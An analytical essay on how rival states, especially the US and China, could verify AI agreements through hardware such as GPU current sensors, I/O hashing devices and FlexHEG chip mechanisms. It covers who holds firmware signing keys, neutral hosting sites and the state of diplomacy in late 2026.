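Tom Kimpson has tested a sensor of the kind that Baker and colleagues describe. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), he clamped a current probe around a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The probe needs no cooperation from the chip and has no access to its data. Software first learned what the current looks like during permitted activity (answering requests and sitting idle), then flagged anything that looked different.

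The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including training Kimpson had tried to disguise. When he hid 188 episodes of training among permitted work, the software caught them all, after a median of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are very good for such a simple sensor, but they come from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, about 1/4,000 as many as DeepSeek-V3. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because a single alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent with anything from one every two weeks to one every hour and a half. At the measured rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, since a large training run would set off thousands of sensors together, but Kimpson did not test this.

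The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the inspected state's own chips. The nuclear experts had a similar difficulty, which they called the initialisation problem. They had to be sure the first item they measured was a warhead before they could compare anything with it.

Kimpson summarises two other studies from 2026 that trained software on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. Gargiulo and Kulp, who also measured a chip's current, could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy on types of model that the software had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip. However, detection fell to as low as 43% for some disguised training that the software had not learned to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari also used readings that the chips report about themselves, so inspectors would have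 to trust the chips' designer.

Baker and colleagues think that distinguishing training from other work is too coarse a check to complete any of their four tasks, because it doesn't show which model a data centre trained or whether the data broke the rules.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records everything entering or leaving a data centre. The device computes hashes of the traffic, which are codes that work like checksums. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the inspected state keeps the data. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the state has to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that it fits the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 of them would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

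The design deals with the double trust problem unusually well because it doesn't need a processor that both states trust. Cankaya and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on one because Ilhan and colleagues found in a 2026 survey that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Instead, simple glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres so that both sides receive the same signals. The inspected state can see that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can compute the hashes on equipment they trust. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose them.

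The device is so far only a specification. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would monitor only the data centre's outside connections, so it could stop a state from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work over the cables, but it would not directly show the work itself. Declared work would still have to be re-run in a separate guarded facility, where the problem of whose chips to use remains unsolved. Because all traffic would pass through the device, the inspected state would want to be very sure that nobody could use it to cut the data centre off.

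Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put the checks closer to the AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes them as a tamper-proof enclosure combined with a separate processor that checks how the chip is used. The full version would mainly go into new chips, so older ones would run for years with few or no guarantees. Early versions may also be unable to combine strong security with more sophisticated rules.

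A FlexHEG could either report violations or prevent them by blocking forbidden work. A rival state is unlikely to welcome a chip that needs outside approval to keep working, because such a chip has a disclosed remote shut-off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a milder agreement in which states add the mechanism to a significant share of their data-centre chips and use it only to show each other that they are complying. If a state broke the rules or stopped providing evidence, the others would retaliate, but its chips would keep running. Rivals could probably accept this version sooner, since a fault or backdoor in the reporting would do less damage than one in a mechanism that can stop the chips.

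In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of a FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Funding was modest at the time. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and another $2 to 10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. Together, that would buy about 200 to 470 AI chips at $30,000 each.

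## How suspicion of suppliers affects international agreement on AI verification

Even if engineers could build a reliable FlexHEG, the United States and China would each have to let equipment in their own data centres report to the other. Both governments have warned for years that foreign equipment might do this.

### One function, two readings

Many functions that would help to verify an agreement would also help a spy or a saboteur.

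| Function | What the inspecting state gains | What the chip's owner may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | A count of chips and where they are | A map of its data centres |
| Signed record of a chip's work | Evidence that no forbidden training took place | A view of its secret projects |
| Compulsory updates | Rules that keep up with new methods | A way to add hidden functions later |
| Licence that expires | Confidence that a violator's chips will stop | A remote shut-off |

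Both readings can be correct, so better explanations won't remove the suspicion. American officials faced this problem in 1978, when the Carter administration was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The system's messages would have carried digital signatures that the United States could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, showed that such signatures could also carry hidden information. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so the system might have revealed to the Soviet Union which silos held missiles.

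AI chips pose a further difficulty because Americans proposed many of these verification functions as ways to enforce export controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, cites a study of chip mechanisms that could exempt products from American export rules and an analysis called *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Citing a work doesn't imply endorsing it, but that title could make a Chinese official suspicious.

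*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US could use a defence contract to have NVIDIA's engineers work on verification hardware, and could compel the company to prioritise the contract. This might be the quickest way to get good hardware. But the US would then be asking China to accept a device that the Pentagon had paid for, and some of the devices under discussion would block forbidden computations.

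Chinese suspicion was already high after the dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chip. In August 2025 a social media account linked to Chinese state television claimed, without offering proof, that someone could shut down an H20 remotely through a hardware backdoor. That month NVIDIA's David Reber also warned that kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that the United States already monitors chip exports heavily and may demand much more intrusive reporting.

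The origin of a chip's verification function probably matters less than whether the function applies to both sides. The Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips, so data centres in the United States would not have to prove anything to China. Under an agreement between equals, both countries would install the same device and each would receive reports from the other's. The United States would also find this hard to accept, since it has banned Huawei's equipment from federal agencies without publishing proof of a backdoor.

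### Who would hold the keys

A chip installs new firmware only if someone has signed it with the right key. Whoever holds that key can change what a verification function does after inspectors have approved it.

If one state controls the key that signs firmware updates, it can repair a security flaw quickly without asking anyone. NVIDIA's customers are already in a similar position, because the company signs its own firmware and must obey American law. But the state could also sign a harmful update, or refuse to sign one that its rival needs. The American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 showed how abruptly a government can use such power. A rival has no good reason to accept this arrangement unless it has no other source of chips.

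Several states could share control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* mentions a quorum of states as one possible authority over a chip's rules, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes updates that need a set number of signatures. If n states hold keys and k of them must sign:

states needed to push an update through = k

states needed to block an update = n − k + 1

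| Signatures required | Needed to push through | Needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

The number of keyholders needed to approve an update and the number needed to block it always add up to one more than the total number of keyholders, so any rule that makes a harmful update harder to approve also makes a useful one easier to block. Who holds the keys matters as much as how many must agree. If the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Russia each held one of five keys, requiring three would let the first three countries change the chips in Chinese data centres without China's consent. Requiring four would prevent that, but China and Russia could then hold up an urgent security repair.

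Blocking an update does limited damage if the chip keeps running on the old version. But if the chip needs regular approval to keep running, and a two-of-two rule requires both rivals to sign each approval, either rival could shut the chip off remotely by refusing to sign.

*Technical Options* identifies two more weaknesses. First, an update could change who approves later updates, so a temporary majority might make its control permanent. States could rule out certain changes in advance, but they would then be less able to adapt the rules. Second, proving that nobody had secretly signed another update would probably take evidence from every device that holds the signing key. To address this, chips could reject any update that does not appear in a public log, as some web browsers already do with website certificates.

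States could also let the inspectors see what a chip is doing without giving them the power to stop it. According to *Technical Options*, updates could then be voluntary, because each report would show which version of the rules the chip was using. An owner who distrusted a new version could keep the old one, and the other side would know.

Critics can object that this design only detects violations and cannot stop them. A government might decide that finishing a forbidden training run was worth being caught, and its rivals would then have to impose sanctions or leave the agreement. The inspected state would still be under surveillance, and it would need proof that the device had no hidden way to interfere. That proof is easier to give for a separate device than for a circuit inside the chip. For example, Cankaya and colleagues propose glass splitters that copy the light in a cable and take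 no commands.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that it is extremely difficult to find or create a body that every major power would trust with authority over chips. It proposes using the hardware mechanism itself as the trusted third party, with a fully open design that anyone can audit. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to approve updates, and inspectors would have to confirm that each finished chip matches the open design. No laboratory has publicly confirmed such a match for an AI processor.

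Of these arrangements, a device that can observe activity but not block it looks the most acceptable to rivals as a first step, because an inspected state that misjudged the device could lose some secrets but not its data centres.

### Putting the equipment in a neutral country

If neither rival trusts the other to host the computers that re-run declared work, they could put the computers in a third country, such as Switzerland or Singapore, where neither could seize the building or lock the other out.

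After Crypto AG, neither rival could rely on a neutral government's promise alone, because its intelligence service may hide things from its ministers.

Neutral countries also depend on the great powers for the equipment. In January 2025, the United States announced a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Switzerland. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but a Swiss facility that used NVIDIA chips would still need the US government's consent to replace them.

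In the plan by Baker and colleagues, the inspected state controls the building that houses the computers and checks everything that leaves. Moving the computers to a neutral country would weaken this protection, one of the better ones in the plan, because the state's most valuable models would sit in a building that someone else controls.

To avoid repeating Crypto AG, the state hosting a verification facility should provide little more than land, electricity and guards at the outer gate. Crypto AG's customers bought finished machines from one company and could not study the designs. At the facility, both rivals would have to examine all the equipment and keep their own staff in the building permanently, while the inspected state controlled the inner doors. The participating states would own the facility openly, so that nobody could buy it through a shell company, and would vet the maintenance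 firms as carefully as the hardware. The host would also have to forbid its intelligence service from using the site and let outsiders check that the service complied.

Using several hosts would help prevent false results but not leaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends samples to laboratories in different countries without telling them where the samples came from. Suppose each of three hosts has a 10% chance of secretly helping one rival, independently of the others. If a result is accepted only when all three agree, a false result would require all three to be compromised, and the chance of that is 0.1%. But if all three receive the same secret model, the chance that at least one is compromised is 27%. The hosts also may not be independent. Several Western intelligence services, for example, shared what they knew about Crypto AG's machines.

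A neutral site suits checks that reveal little, such as storing sealed spare devices or comparing hashes. A jointly guarded building on a state's own territory seems safer for work on that state's best models.

### The case that distrust need not prevent agreement

Rivals negotiate verification because they distrust each other, so suspicion alone doesn't rule out an agreement. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo argues that verification would let both countries slow AI development without naively trusting each other, as it did for nuclear weapons.

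The history of nuclear inspections supports this. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans installed an X-ray machine at Votkinsk to look inside missile containers. In 1990, during a dispute over how to use the machine, Soviet officials let some missiles leave without a scan. The two governments then agreed on operating rules. Under a later treaty, New START, the two countries carried out 328 inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

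Missiles are much easier to inspect than computing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that forbidden computing leaves no physical trace in a data centre, whereas nuclear inspectors can tell whether uranium is enriched for weapons. China was also not a party to either treaty. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories held technical exchanges on arms control in the 1990s, but the exchanges ended amid American accusations of Chinese espionage.

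A more recent dispute, over audits of Chinese companies, is more encouraging. For years, Beijing kept American regulators from fully inspecting the companies' auditors, partly because audit papers might contain state secrets. In 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges, Beijing let inspectors examine the papers in Hong Kong, and the American regulator reported complete access that December. The inspections went only one way, so they are weak evidence for a mutual arrangement, but they show that Beijing will accept foreign inspectors when refusing would do it more harm than accepting.

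States could start with measures that don't require them to trust each other's chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes sharing limited information about emerging threats and the best ways to detect dangerous abilities in models, with unofficial talks for less sensitive subjects. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that research on verification may itself be suitable for cooperation between rivals. Stronger measures that still don't depend on this trust include visits by inspectors, interviews and simple limits on the cables between groups of chips.

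These measures would be enough for a modest agreement, such as one to report accidents or declare large data centres. They look less adequate for the agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. A state would try much harder to cheat if it expected a decisive advantage, and Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. So distrust of hardware does less to prevent an agreement than to limit how strict it can be.

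*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the hardware problem more directly. Its twelve authors, from China and western countries, discuss how the US and China could develop verification methods through research that both trust. It makes sense to involve Chinese engineers from the beginning, because Beijing would still see a design as American if its only role were to inspect it at the end. The authors acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

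### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

None of the main public initiatives of 2026 dealt with trust in hardware. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July, came closest. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they ask Washington to back international work on tools that could slow automated AI development across all the leading companies. Those tools would presumably include verification equipment, but the signatories do not specify who would build it or hold its keys. If Washington ran the effort alone, Beijing would have the same reasons for suspicion as with the H20.

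The Paris Call of 9 November lists verification among several urgent priorities. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but does not mention chips. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control. This safety measure also reminds foreign governments using those models that a company abroad can switch them off.

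The Dutch government's page lists nine states and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six states and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. An agreement on the largest models would achieve little without the United States and China.

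UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that isolated, unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that lack them. Those countries would also have to trust foreign chips, and a system of keys shared only by the great powers would give them no say. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to press governments to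 meet the deadline.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though unevenly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. By September they had held a first discussion within their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled another dialogue for November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

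Holding the AI talks inside trade negotiations makes it harder to separate verification from export controls, because negotiators may be tempted to trade one for the other. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American restrictions on AI chips as a threat to the improvement in relations.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise is valuable, but the reports describe no way to check it.

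Before the meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country could run those tests on its own computers, so the exchange could begin before they agree on whose chips to trust.
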